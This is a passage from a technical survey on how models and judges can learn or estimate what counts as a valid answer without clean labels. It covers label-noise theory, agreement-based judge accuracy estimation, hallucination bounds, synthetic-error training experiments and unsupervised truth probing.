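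The learner doesn't need to know the noise rate n exactly. If one of the candidate judges is perfect, the lowest observed error approaches n as the data grow, so Angluin and Laird could estimate n from the noisy labels themselves. This estimate is unreliable if no candidate is perfect. A lowest observed error of 26% could mean a perfect judge and 26% noise, or a judge with 10% error and 20% noise. The learner can still pick the best judge but can't tell how accurate it is.

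Noisy labels can rank a worse judge above a better one when the flip rate depends on whether the item is valid, which *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) calls class-conditional noise. Unit tests are a natural example. Suppose half of all programs are correct, and the tests pass every correct program and, at random, 40% of the incorrect ones. Judge A rejects 10% of correct programs and accepts no incorrect ones, so its error rate is 5%. Judge B accepts every correct program and 30% of the incorrect ones, so its error rate is 15%. Measured against the test results, A's error rate is 25% and B's is 23%. B scores better because the tests also pass many of the incorrect programs it accepts.

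Balanced accuracy against the test results puts the judges in the right order, at about 82% for A and 75% for B (the true figures are 95% and 85%). It works for the same reason that two batches did. The programs that passed and the programs that failed are two groups with different shares of valid items, and the difference between a judge's acceptance rates in the two groups is proportional to how well it separates valid from invalid.

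The same quantity appears in reinforcement learning with an imperfect verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, explains that if the verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is right, they scale the training signal by a factor J. J is one minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate, which gives 0.6 for the unit tests above and 1 − 2n when both rates are n. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that such errors mainly slow learning when J is positive, and its experiments on programming tasks show the predicted boundary at J = 0.

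These results require label errors that don't follow a pattern the learner could pick up. Suppose a checker marks every answer in an unusual notation invalid, correct answers in this notation make up 10% of the data, and all other labels are right. A perfect judge then has an observed error of 10%, while a judge that has learned to reject the notation has none. More data only makes the learner more likely to settle on the wrong rule. This checker mislabels just 10% of items, but it does more harm than random flips on 40%, which would only slow learning.

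Noise can vary from item to item without doing this damage. Human experts presumably mislabel difficult items more often than easy ones, and learning theorists call noise *Massart noise* if its flip rate varies but stays below one half on every item. The perfect judge still has the lowest observed error in that case, though observed error can rank two imperfect judges in the wrong order, because mistakes on difficult items raise it by less. The checker above breaks the condition because it is wrong about the unusual notation every time.

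An adversary who can tamper with the examples themselves needs to control an even smaller share of them. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that a learner aiming for an error below ε can fail if an adversary controls a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the examples. For an error below 10%, that is one example in eleven. In the proof, as Diochnos presents it, two rules disagree about only one item, which makes up 10% of the honest data. The adversary uses its whole share to show that item with the wrong label. The learner then sees the item marked valid and invalid equally often, whichever rule is true.

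### Judging the judges by their agreement

Sometimes there are no labels, but several judges have looked at the same items. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with patient records, where different observers had recorded the same facts and nobody knew the true ones. Their method starts with a guess at the true answers, which can be a majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each observer is wrong. It then uses those error rates to reweigh the observers' answers and improve the guess, and repeats both steps. The procedure can settle on a solution that is only locally the best, and researchers later found more direct methods.

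An example with three judges shows why this can work. Suppose half the items are valid, and judges A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, on both valid and invalid items. Their errors are independent, so whether A is wrong about an item doesn't affect the probability that B is wrong about it. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. A and C agree 66% of the time, and B and C 62%.

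Someone who sees only these three agreement rates can recover the accuracies. Define each judge's edge as twice its accuracy minus one, so that a judge at chance has an edge of zero. Twice the agreement rate of two judges, minus one, equals the product of their edges. That gives 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves the square of A's edge:

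0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So A's edge is 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, B's is 0.6 and C's is 0.4, and the three accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. If it is −0.8, the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. Two judges would not have been enough, because A and B agreeing on 74% of items also fits accuracies of 98% and 75%.

The votes don't determine the sign, because swapping valid and invalid items and replacing each accuracy p with 1 − p leaves every vote unchanged. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) resolves this by assuming that most of the judges beat chance. Checking one item on which all three judges agree would also give the right sign with a probability of about 99%, because they are all right on 50.4% of items and all wrong on 0.6%.

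Jaffe and colleagues also drop the simplifications in this example. Their method allows a judge to have different accuracies on valid and invalid items, and it estimates the share of valid items without labels, from how triples of judges vote together. The errors in these estimates shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items.

But the calculation depends heavily on independence. Suppose the judges are as accurate as before, and A's errors are still independent of the others', but B and C are both wrong on 12% of items instead of the 6% expected by chance. Their agreement rises from 62% to 74%. The same formula now gives estimated accuracies of 78% for A, 92% for B and 78% for C. A, the best judge, appears tied with C, the worst, and the mistake can't be detected from the three agreement rates.

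It can fail completely. A, B and C might all respond to how well written an output is, when half the outputs are well written and writing quality is unrelated to validity. If they judge writing quality correctly 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, with independent errors, their agreement rates are exactly those of the first example.

| Situation | True accuracies of A, B and C | Accuracies estimated from agreement |
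|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90%, 80%, 70% | 90%, 80%, 70% |
| B and C share some errors | 90%, 80%, 70% | 78%, 92%, 78% |
| All three respond to style | 50%, 50%, 50% | 90%, 80%, 70% |

What agreement measures is how closely the judges track whatever they have in common, and validity is only one candidate for that.

More judges make some of these failures detectable. Four judges have six pairwise agreement rates but only four accuracies to explain them, so the rates can contradict the assumption of independence. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) analyses a "cartel", a group of judges whose votes track a shared target other than the truth. When the other judges track the truth, the cartel adds a second pattern to how the judges' votes vary together, and a small cartel does little harm to the combined verdict. If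 every judge belongs to the cartel, there is only one pattern, so the votes pass all of these checks.

Even when two patterns are visible in the data, telling which is which takes an assumption or outside information. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that separates quality from other influences that language-model judges share, such as a preference for long answers. It reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining judges. The method identifies which recovered factor is quality either by assuming it is the strongest one or by using a small set of human-rated examples.

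### From generating to judging

A language model trained only on valid text has seen no labels and no votes from other judges. Kalai and colleagues connected the errors such a model generates to the errors it would make as a judge. Their result generalises an earlier one from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

The link runs through their Is-It-Valid problem. Let V be the set of valid outputs and E the set of plausible errors. The valid half of the test follows the frequencies of the training text, and the other half consists of uniform draws from E. The language model itself now serves as the judge. It accepts an output if the probability it gives that output is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. If err is the rate at which the model generates errors and err_IIV is its error rate on this test, then

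err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's outputs that this judge would accept and the share of the training text it would accept.

The proof counts the judge's two kinds of mistake, accepting errors and rejecting valid outputs. Each error that the judge accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates such errors at least as often as a uniform draw from E would. If the judge rejects 30% of the training text, all of which is valid, and δ is zero, then the model also puts 30% of its probability on outputs that the judge rejects. Very little of that 30% can be on valid outputs, because there are only |V| of them and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is on errors, so the model generates errors with at least that probability. The factor of two appears because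 each kind of mistake can occur in only half of the test.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model that must name a date gives each of the 365 dates probability 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model, used as a judge, rejects every date and gets half the test wrong. Here δ is zero, and the bound requires an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is very slightly higher.

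For facts like these, with no pattern to learn, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate from the training text alone. The bound is roughly the share of facts that appear in that text exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts a term that depends on the number of training examples, which lowers the bound by nearly 12 percentage points for a million examples and by half a point for a billion.

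A model that may abstain can still avoid errors, for example by always answering "I don't know". If the training text gave dates instead, δ is 1 for this model, and the right-hand side of the bound is negative. Kalai and colleagues note that a system that looks up a fixed set of questions, does sums with a calculator and otherwise declines to answer would never hallucinate. The bound shows only that a model without errors must be badly calibrated in their sense when the Is-It-Valid problem is hard and errors greatly outnumber valid outputs. Pretraining discourages such miscalibration, because if δ were not zero, rescaling the probabilities of the accepted outputs would improve the model's fit to the text. A *useful* abstaining model also needs a way to tell which of its answers to withhold, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

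The inequality also implies that a good, calibrated generator is a good judge on the Is-It-Valid test, even though it learned from positive examples alone. If a model has an error rate of 2%, |V|/|E| is 1% and δ is zero, its error on the test is at most 1.5%. However, the invalid items in the test are drawn uniformly from E, and most of them are mistakes the model would hardly ever make. Any error with a probability above 1/|E| is judged valid, including the mistakes the model makes most often, which a judge would most need to catch.

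Is-It-Valid uses labels only to score judges, so the theorem doesn't show how much better a judge trained on labelled errors would do. Such a judge could do no better on an unseen birthday, because labels on other people's birthdays don't help. It might do much better on proofs and programs, where validity follows from the content.

### Whether language models' outputs meet the conditions

The method with two batches requires the valid items in one batch to resemble the valid items in the other, and likewise for the invalid ones. Taking the batches from a strong model and a weak one, with benchmark scores of 80% and 40% as the known shares, can violate this requirement. Suppose the strong model writes half its answers in a polished style and the weak model 30%, whether or not the answers are valid. These are the same counts as in the worked example, so the equations would again yield 60%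 for valid outputs and 10% for invalid ones, and a judge built on that result would reward polish. Using one model on easy and hard questions has a similar problem, because answers to hard questions differ from answers to easy ones in many ways besides validity. Mixing the batches from a single pool to get the right shares would first require the labels that the method is meant to replace.

Labels are flipped at random mainly when experimenters do the flipping. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, against 76% with clean rewards, but another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed at 30%. Real checkers' mistakes follow patterns. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and most often they had been rejected because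 of differences in language, formatting or notation. Expert labels on prose proofs may come closer to Massart noise, but only if most experts would judge each proof correctly. A proof with a subtle gap that most readers miss violates this condition, and such gaps are what one would most like a judge to learn about. Corrections that rely on known error rates don't solve the problem during RLVR, because Moya and colleagues showed that one generally can't determine from its own records what the verifier wrongly accepts.

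Independence is the least plausible of the conditions. Language models share much of their training data, their architecture and often their judging prompts. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives these as reasons to model the dependence explicitly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of three leading models from different companies. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that a measure of disagreement gives a unanimous panel a score of zero whether the panel is right or wrong. Auditing a few items would reveal far more about such a panel than adding another model's vote.

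Of the conditions, language models come closest to meeting calibration, at least after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions that show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. The models people use have been through that later training, so δ may be large for them. If so, the bound sets little or no minimum on their error rates.

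## Experiments that train models on correct and incorrect answers together

A theorem can establish what some learner could work out from a set of examples, but a language model is one particular learner, pretrained only to predict text. To find out what it learns from a mix of right and wrong answers, experimenters write the training text themselves, so they know which answers the model has seen and how often.

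Krestnikov ran the most direct test. His main training text gives one correct and one incorrect step-by-step solution to each problem in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving or differentiation, without labeling which is correct. If a model trained on this text assigns more than half of the probability to the correct solutions, the cause must be in the solutions themselves.

The incorrect solutions contain either random or coherent errors. In one problem, the task is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. A *random error* is an isolated slip, such as writing 2x + 11 in the last step, which doesn't help predict the slip in the next problem. A *coherent error* comes from applying one false rule to every problem of the same type. For example, the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c gives 2x + 5 here, and knowing the rule is enough to predict the wrong answer to every similar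 problem.

### Counting every possible error

A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Researchers usually test whether it favours correct answers by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. This comparison overstates how much the model favours correct answers when errors can take many forms.

Suppose a problem has ten possible random errors, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error 5%. The correct solution is then favored ten to one in every comparison with a single error, although the model produces an error half the time. With twenty possible errors, the ratio would be twenty to one. So an experimenter can raise the score just by making the errors more varied.

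Krestnikov's remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the errors that could have occurred:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible errors)

The model in the example has a share of 50%, regardless of the number of possible errors. A share above 50% means that the correct solution has gained probability beyond its frequency in the training text. The calculation is possible because a program generated the errors and can list all of them, about 12 per problem on average.

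The table gives both measures for four sizes of model. Size is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Parameters | Random errors: share of the correct solution | Random errors: correct solution beats the one error in the text | Coherent errors: share of the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
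| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the errors are random, the largest of these models modestly favours correct solutions. The one-to-one comparison exaggerates its advantage over chance about fourfold. The smaller models show no preference on the full count, though they appear to have a strong one in the one-to-one comparison.

The smallest model's share of 18.6% doesn't mean that it favours errors, because small models are bad at mathematics and give some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in the training text. Krestnikov estimated the size of this effect by training models only on correct solutions to a related set of problems. Their share should have been 100%, but it was 99.7% at 86 million parameters and only 64.1% at 3.5 million. The small models could therefore have a slight preference for correct answers that this measure misses.

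The model size at which the preference appears also depends on the data. In a second set of training texts, each problem appeared with only one solution, either correct or incorrect. The share at 86 million parameters was almost the same, 59.4%, but it was already 57.6% at 12 million. The preference also persisted when the text contained four random errors for every correct solution. A model that copied these frequencies would have given the correct solution 20%, but the model with 86 million parameters gave it 36%.

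With coherent errors, the preference disappears at every size. Each problem has only one possible wrong solution, so neither measure can make the model look better than it is. The shares fall slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions are a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities. On problems where both solutions have the same length, the shares range from 46.7% to 49.3%.

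When models have no preference for correct answers, they favour the answers that are more common in training. The smallest model favoured the false solution on 72% of problems when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and on 90% when 80% did. Krestnikov found the same lack of preference with real text, using Wikipedia paragraphs in which every "France" was replaced with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models trained on a mix of original and altered paragraphs favoured the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

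### Errors that a model can predict

Krestnikov first explained the preference for correct answers by compression. A short true rule covers thousands of correct solutions, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one by one, so it should prefer the correct solutions. If compression were the whole explanation, this preference should be stronger when the false system is more complicated.

An early version of the work seemed to confirm this. When the false solutions followed two rules chosen at random instead of one, the model's success rate in one-to-one comparisons rose from 47% to 79%, and with ten rules it reached 90%. But the correct solution's share of the probability, measured against all possible errors together, was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. The model had divided the same probability of error among more answers. Another experiment, which varied how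 many constants a false rule had to store, failed for a similar reason.

Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference grows with the complexity of the false system. He also withdrew the claims that the preference exists at every size and that coherent errors do better than the truth, a result that was due to their length. The paper still uses compression in its title and as a motivation.

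A later experiment suggests that the outcome depends on whether the model can predict the error from the problem. It tested models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on problems that were not in the training text. Half of the training solutions were wrong, and only the method of choosing the errors varied.

| How the training text chose the error | Share of the correct solution |
|---|---|
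| At random | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| By a formula that the models failed to learn | 53.2% to 56.1% |
| By two or three digits of the problem | 47.6% to 49.2% |
| By one digit of the problem | 43.1% to 44.7% |
| By a single coherent rule | 49.3% to 50.7% |

The formula that the models failed to learn and the one that uses a single digit are both rules. But the models favored correct answers over errors from the unlearned formula, just as they did over random errors. This fits the prediction account better than an account based on whether the errors follow a rule.

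The correct solution was still more probable than the error that the digit selected. At 474 million parameters, it held 65% of their combined probability. Much of the remaining probability on false answers lay on errors that the digit did not select. The 43% may reflect less certainty about the correct answer rather than a preference for the false system, but Krestnikov's saved results are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

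The preference against random errors is also less reliable on new problems. The 59.0% came from problems in the training text. On unseen problems, the share was 45.5% for a model of the same design with 86 million parameters and 51.2% for one with 413 million. The clear preferences in the table above come from models of a newer design, Qwen3, so size may not be the only reason for them.

One coherent rule, which added a fixed number to the first product in a solution and left the other steps correct, doesn't fit the pattern. There was only one possible error per problem, and correct and incorrect solutions had matching lengths, yet the correct solution received 62.6% of the probability at 3.5 million parameters and 55.6% at 86 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. Perhaps the false answer was harder to compute, since the model had to find the right product before adding to it, whereas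 the false rule "a(b + c) equals ab + c" saves a multiplication. The result does show that models can still favor the correct answer when the error is coherent.

### Averaging out independent errors

The variety of errors that spoils the one-to-one comparison can help a model answer correctly. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 40% and each of ten wrong answers 6%. If it always writes the most probable answer, it will be correct, even though the wrong answers have a combined probability of 60%.

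In Krestnikov's experiments, the share measure shows no preference in the main data at 12 million parameters. But at that size, models whose training data included random errors solved 46.7% of test problems, compared with 31.7% for models whose training data included coherent errors. At 86 million parameters, the figures were 52.8% and 35.5%.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, had already used the same effect to build chess models that outplayed the people they imitated. They trained 50-million-parameter models on transcripts of games from the website Lichess, leaving out players above a chosen rating. The transcripts contained the moves and the final result, but not the players' ratings or the rules of chess. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1500, as did models trained on players rated up to 1300.

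The models did so only when they nearly always chose their most probable move. A model that samples moves in proportion to their probabilities is in effect letting a random player from the data make each move. Zhang and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting, that sampling this way can't beat the best player on average. Choosing the most probable move amounts to a majority vote, which removes blunders that only a few players would make in a given position. Choosing moves this way raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions.

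A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the data, because these players chose more similar moves in common positions. When most players make the same mistake, a majority vote over their moves can't correct it.

Krestnikov's later experiments include an extreme case of this. When all the wrong solutions follow one rule, the false answer appears as often as the true one. The chess models also show why surpassing its teachers is weaker evidence of a model's judgement than it sounds, since a model can follow the majority in every position even if it cannot tell where the majority is wrong.

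### Recognising truthful sources

In Krestnikov's main text, one solution gives no information about whether the next is correct. On the web, however, some sources are right more often than others, and a model could learn to recognise them. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models learn to distinguish truth from falsehood this way. They use "persona" to mean a group of sources that are similarly reliable and share other recognisable features, such as a formal style.

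For their first piece of evidence, they took Alpaca, a model that can already answer questions, and trained it further on truthful answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. On test questions about unrelated facts, the proportion of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on untruthful answers instead lowered it to 10%. About 160 examples worked as well as four times as many, which suggests that the training brought out a distinction the model had already learned.

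This may have looked easier than it was because the right answer to the questions is often "no". On a separate set of misconceptions, human graders found an increase from only 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

For a cleaner test, Joshi and colleagues trained small models on equations labeled with invented sources. Each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. In one version, two sources nearly always used the true meanings and a third nearly always used the false ones. Other sources appeared with only three of the four operators. The model predicted the fourth operator's true meaning for sources that had been truthful on the other three, and its false meaning for those that had been untruthful.

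In the other version, each of the first three sources was truthful about a different pair of operators, so there was no group of truthful sources. The model tended to predict the false meaning even for the most truthful of the new sources, because the source most similar to that one was wrong about the fourth operator.

Here the model learned which sources go together. Joshi and colleagues chose at random which meaning of each operator to call true. Swapping true and false would leave the data unchanged, as it would with the votes of several judges, so other information is needed to tell which group of sources is truthful.

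Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained models on examples without source names or style cues. Each example has two statements, such as a country's capital followed by a person's nationality. The answers are either both correct or both random. A model can predict the second answer better if it detects whether the first is correct.

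The benefit has a simple formula. If a fraction ρ of the examples is true and there are very many possible answers, knowing whether an example is true saves, on average,

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits

in predicting the second answer. That is one bit when half the examples are true, and only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Even the smaller benefit was enough for models trained on 99% true examples to learn to distinguish true examples from false ones. The models memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, and at first they predicted the right second answer with near certainty whether or not the first was right. The distinction appeared quite suddenly in their internal states after about 7,500 steps. At about the same time, they became less confident in the memorised second answer when the first was wrong.

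Ravfogel and colleagues worked out a mechanism for this in a simplified model. The model retrieves the answer it memorised for the first subject and combines it with the answer in the text so that the two cancel out if they match. A later step rescales the result to a fixed size. After a match, little remains besides the prediction for the second fact, so rescaling amplifies it. The prediction comes out weaker after a mismatch because the answers that didn't cancel take up part of the fixed size.

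The distinction between true and false statements still appeared when only one example in 1,000 was false. It did not appear in fully trainable models when every example was true, as one would expect if true statements alone rule nothing out. However, a simplified model with part of its design fixed learned the distinction from true examples alone.

The "truth" in this experiment is whatever answer the text most often gives for a subject, and the false answers are random. A misconception that most texts repeat would count as true. The account also requires false statements to occur near one another in real text. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But such labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly reports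 that a strike did not take place would add to the "false" count, so this is weak evidence that actual falsehoods cluster.

The test of Llama 3 8B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text, is more persuasive. The model gave the correct ending of a new statement a probability about 4.6 times lower after two false statements than after two true ones. This means it detects whether the preceding text is true, but uses that information to continue false text with more falsehoods.

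### Judging before producing

All of these experiments infer a preference from probabilities, internal states or the answers that models produce, whereas Davidson and colleagues asked models directly whether an answer was right. They made up 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten sentences expressing each one. They then trained eight open models, from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families, on these sentences. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters and had already learned to follow instructions, but the new training contained no questions and no examples of judging answers.

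The models learned to judge the facts before they could produce them. At some points in training, a model could recognise facts at well above chance but almost never produce them when asked. The gap usually closed with more training, though it persisted throughout in one of the smaller models. The loss, which measures how well a model predicts its training text, fell smoothly during this period and did not show when the gap opened.

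However, the false candidates were fairly easy to reject. To test the fact about Hoibalbali, Davidson and colleagues asked whether it cures malaria, a real disease that the models had already learned a lot about. They avoided pairing Hoibalbali with another invented disease because that question would have no clear answer. A model could therefore do well by accepting any pairing of two invented names, without having learned which names belonged together.

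In the second phase, the models trained on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. Their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and then levelled off. It levelled off at a higher point in larger models and in those that had trained on the invented facts for longer.

The third phase replaced the answer to each fact in the training sentences. The models soon produced the new answer and stopped producing the old one, but they accepted both when asked. Nothing in the training text marked the old answer as false, so the models had no way to learn that the new answer replaced it. For some of these facts, accepting both isn't clearly a mistake, because a drug can cure two diseases.

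Davidson and colleagues looked for the same patterns in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, which were leading models earlier in 2026. They could not control the training data, so they used facts that the web covers to different degrees: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models did best on recent and widely reported facts and worst on the lottery. They could often recognise facts between these extremes but not produce them. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones.

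Some of that gap arises because a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, while a guess at a score is almost never right. But a model that knew half the scores and guessed on the rest would judge 75% of candidates correctly, and GPT 5.4 judged 84% correctly, so it had some ability to recognise scores it couldn't produce.

This advantage disappears when the results are averaged over all three kinds of fact. GPT 5.4 produced 45% of the answers. If it judged those correctly and guessed on the rest, it would be right 72.5% of the time, and it was actually right 73% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 65% of the answers, so the same calculation gives 82.5%, and it was actually right 83% of the time.

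More reasoning before answering did little to improve these judgements. It mostly made GPT 5.4 more likely to say yes. The model accepted 90% of correct statements, up from 82%, and rejected 61% of false ones, down from 64%.

A final test used the American song charts, where only one song can hold a given rank each week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the rank a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. Davidson and colleagues interpret this as a trace of the state in which a model accepts both old and new answers, but an imprecise memory for dates would produce the same result.

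### From synthetic errors to web text

Researchers who write the training text themselves can change one property of the errors while keeping the other properties fixed, which they can't do with web text. Such experiments can show that a property is enough to cause an effect, but not how common that property is in web text. Web text includes typos, which resemble random errors, and popular myths, which resemble coherent ones.

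Krestnikov's measure is hard to apply there because it requires a list of every possible error. He tried it on Wikipedia paragraphs in which one name could be replaced with any of about 2,800 others. Even a model trained only on unaltered paragraphs gave the original name just 5.6% of the probability, so the measure could not detect a preference.

Web text also contains something close to labels, such as corrections, retractions, marked homework and the fact-checking sites that Joshi and colleagues mention. So if a model trained on web text can tell true from false, it may not have learned to do so from an unlabelled mixture.

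In most of these experiments, the only text that contradicts a false rule is the correct solution to the same problem. On the web, a false claim about the distance between two cities also conflicts with maps, timetables and travellers' accounts. Krestnikov began to test the effect of such conflicts by adding steps that check a coherent false result against another area of mathematics. The correct solution then won 71% of comparisons at 3.5 million parameters, up from 47%, and 60% at 86 million, up from 51%. He did not calculate the share over all possible errors for this version, so part of the increase may come from the one-to-one comparison. Still, coherent errors may fare worse on the web than they did in isolation.

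It is unclear how much model size would change these results. Between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, the share of the correct solution did not trend upward with model size, whether the errors were random or coherent. But the largest model tested is far smaller than the leading models, and each was trained on less than half of its training text.

As models write more of the web, the errors on it are changing too. On the basketball, share-price and lottery questions, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash accepted the same false statement 1.4 to 3.3 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. A model that learns from the output of both would have fewer independent errors to average out.

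## What trained models can tell about validity without new labels

A language model can write something false even when it has learned a good deal about what is true, as Llama 3 8B did in Ravfogel and colleagues' test. Researchers have tried to find out what such models have learned by reading their internal states, searching for labels that are consistent with each other, and asking the models to judge answers or to give several answers and compare them. These methods give the model no new labels, although labels are often used in other ways.

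### Reading a judgement from activations

As a language model processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Researchers usually train probes on labelled examples, but Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained one without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

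CCS turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The most obvious difference between them is the last word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. The probe then gives the "Yes" text a probability p⁺ of being true and the "No" text a probability p⁻. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

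[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could meet this condition by assigning 50% to everything, so the second term penalises that. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, a pair with 0.5 and 0.5 has 0.25, and a pair with 0.9 and 0.8 has 1.13.

Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 give the same loss as 0.9 and 0.1, so the loss doesn't determine which side is true. The votes of several judges don't determine this either. Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment of true and false was more accurate on the test set, which requires labels. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the false side. Joining a claim from each side with "and" always produces a false statement, so the side that contains these statements must be the false one.

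Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' direct answers were right 67.2% of the time and a probe trained on labels 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between them. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before each test question, the accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on that model did not fall. Most of the other models were not misled by the wrong answers.

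The main objection to CCS is that many properties other than truth meet its conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions does. For example, a probe can give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

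The theorem shows that such a probe exists, but it may not be a simple one, and training may not find it. In practice, though, Schouten and Bloem (2025) point out in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that there are often fewer training examples than dimensions in the activations. A linear probe can then fit almost any division of the training questions, so the division CCS finds depends on what stands out most in the activations.

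Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two standard unsupervised methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The two standard methods sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and so did CCS from many of its random starting points. A probe trained on labels could still tell positive reviews from negative ones, so the model did contain that information.

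In a more realistic version, each prompt included a line such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion. They may have found the model's representation of what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may instead only register whether Alice's word matches the word in the answer, which would explain the result equally well.

Schouten and Bloem later trained probes on Llama 2 7B, removing one term of the loss at a time. On film reviews, full CCS reached 87%, the confidence term alone reached 81%, and the consistency term alone, which expresses the logical idea behind the method, reached only 60%. They found that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary most. That often works because experimenters build the pairs to differ in little besides truth. Their own version selects directions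 that are consistent relative to how much the activations vary. It performs about as well as CCS and doesn't depend on a random starting point.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes another fix, which first sorts the pairs into groups with similar activations and then subtracts each group's averages. This would remove the difference between bananas and sheds. But if the groups happened to be split by which answer was true, it would also remove the difference between true and false answers.

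Even with labels, it is hard to say where in a model to look, and someone without labels would have to choose a layer without being able to test it. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on labelled statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, these probes got negated statements almost exactly backwards. They got them right only from the middle layers on, and probes for arithmetic worked only in even later layers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained with labels carry over between most kinds of statement but fail on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear.

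### Labels that predict one another

Suppose a model reads a hundred solutions to mathematics problems, each marked true or false, and has to guess the mark on another. If the marks follow correctness and the model has some grasp of correctness, the guess is easy. If the marks are random, it's hopeless. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, turned this into a method for labelling data, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), which looks for the set of labels that makes all such guesses as easy as possible. It gives each candidate set of labels the score

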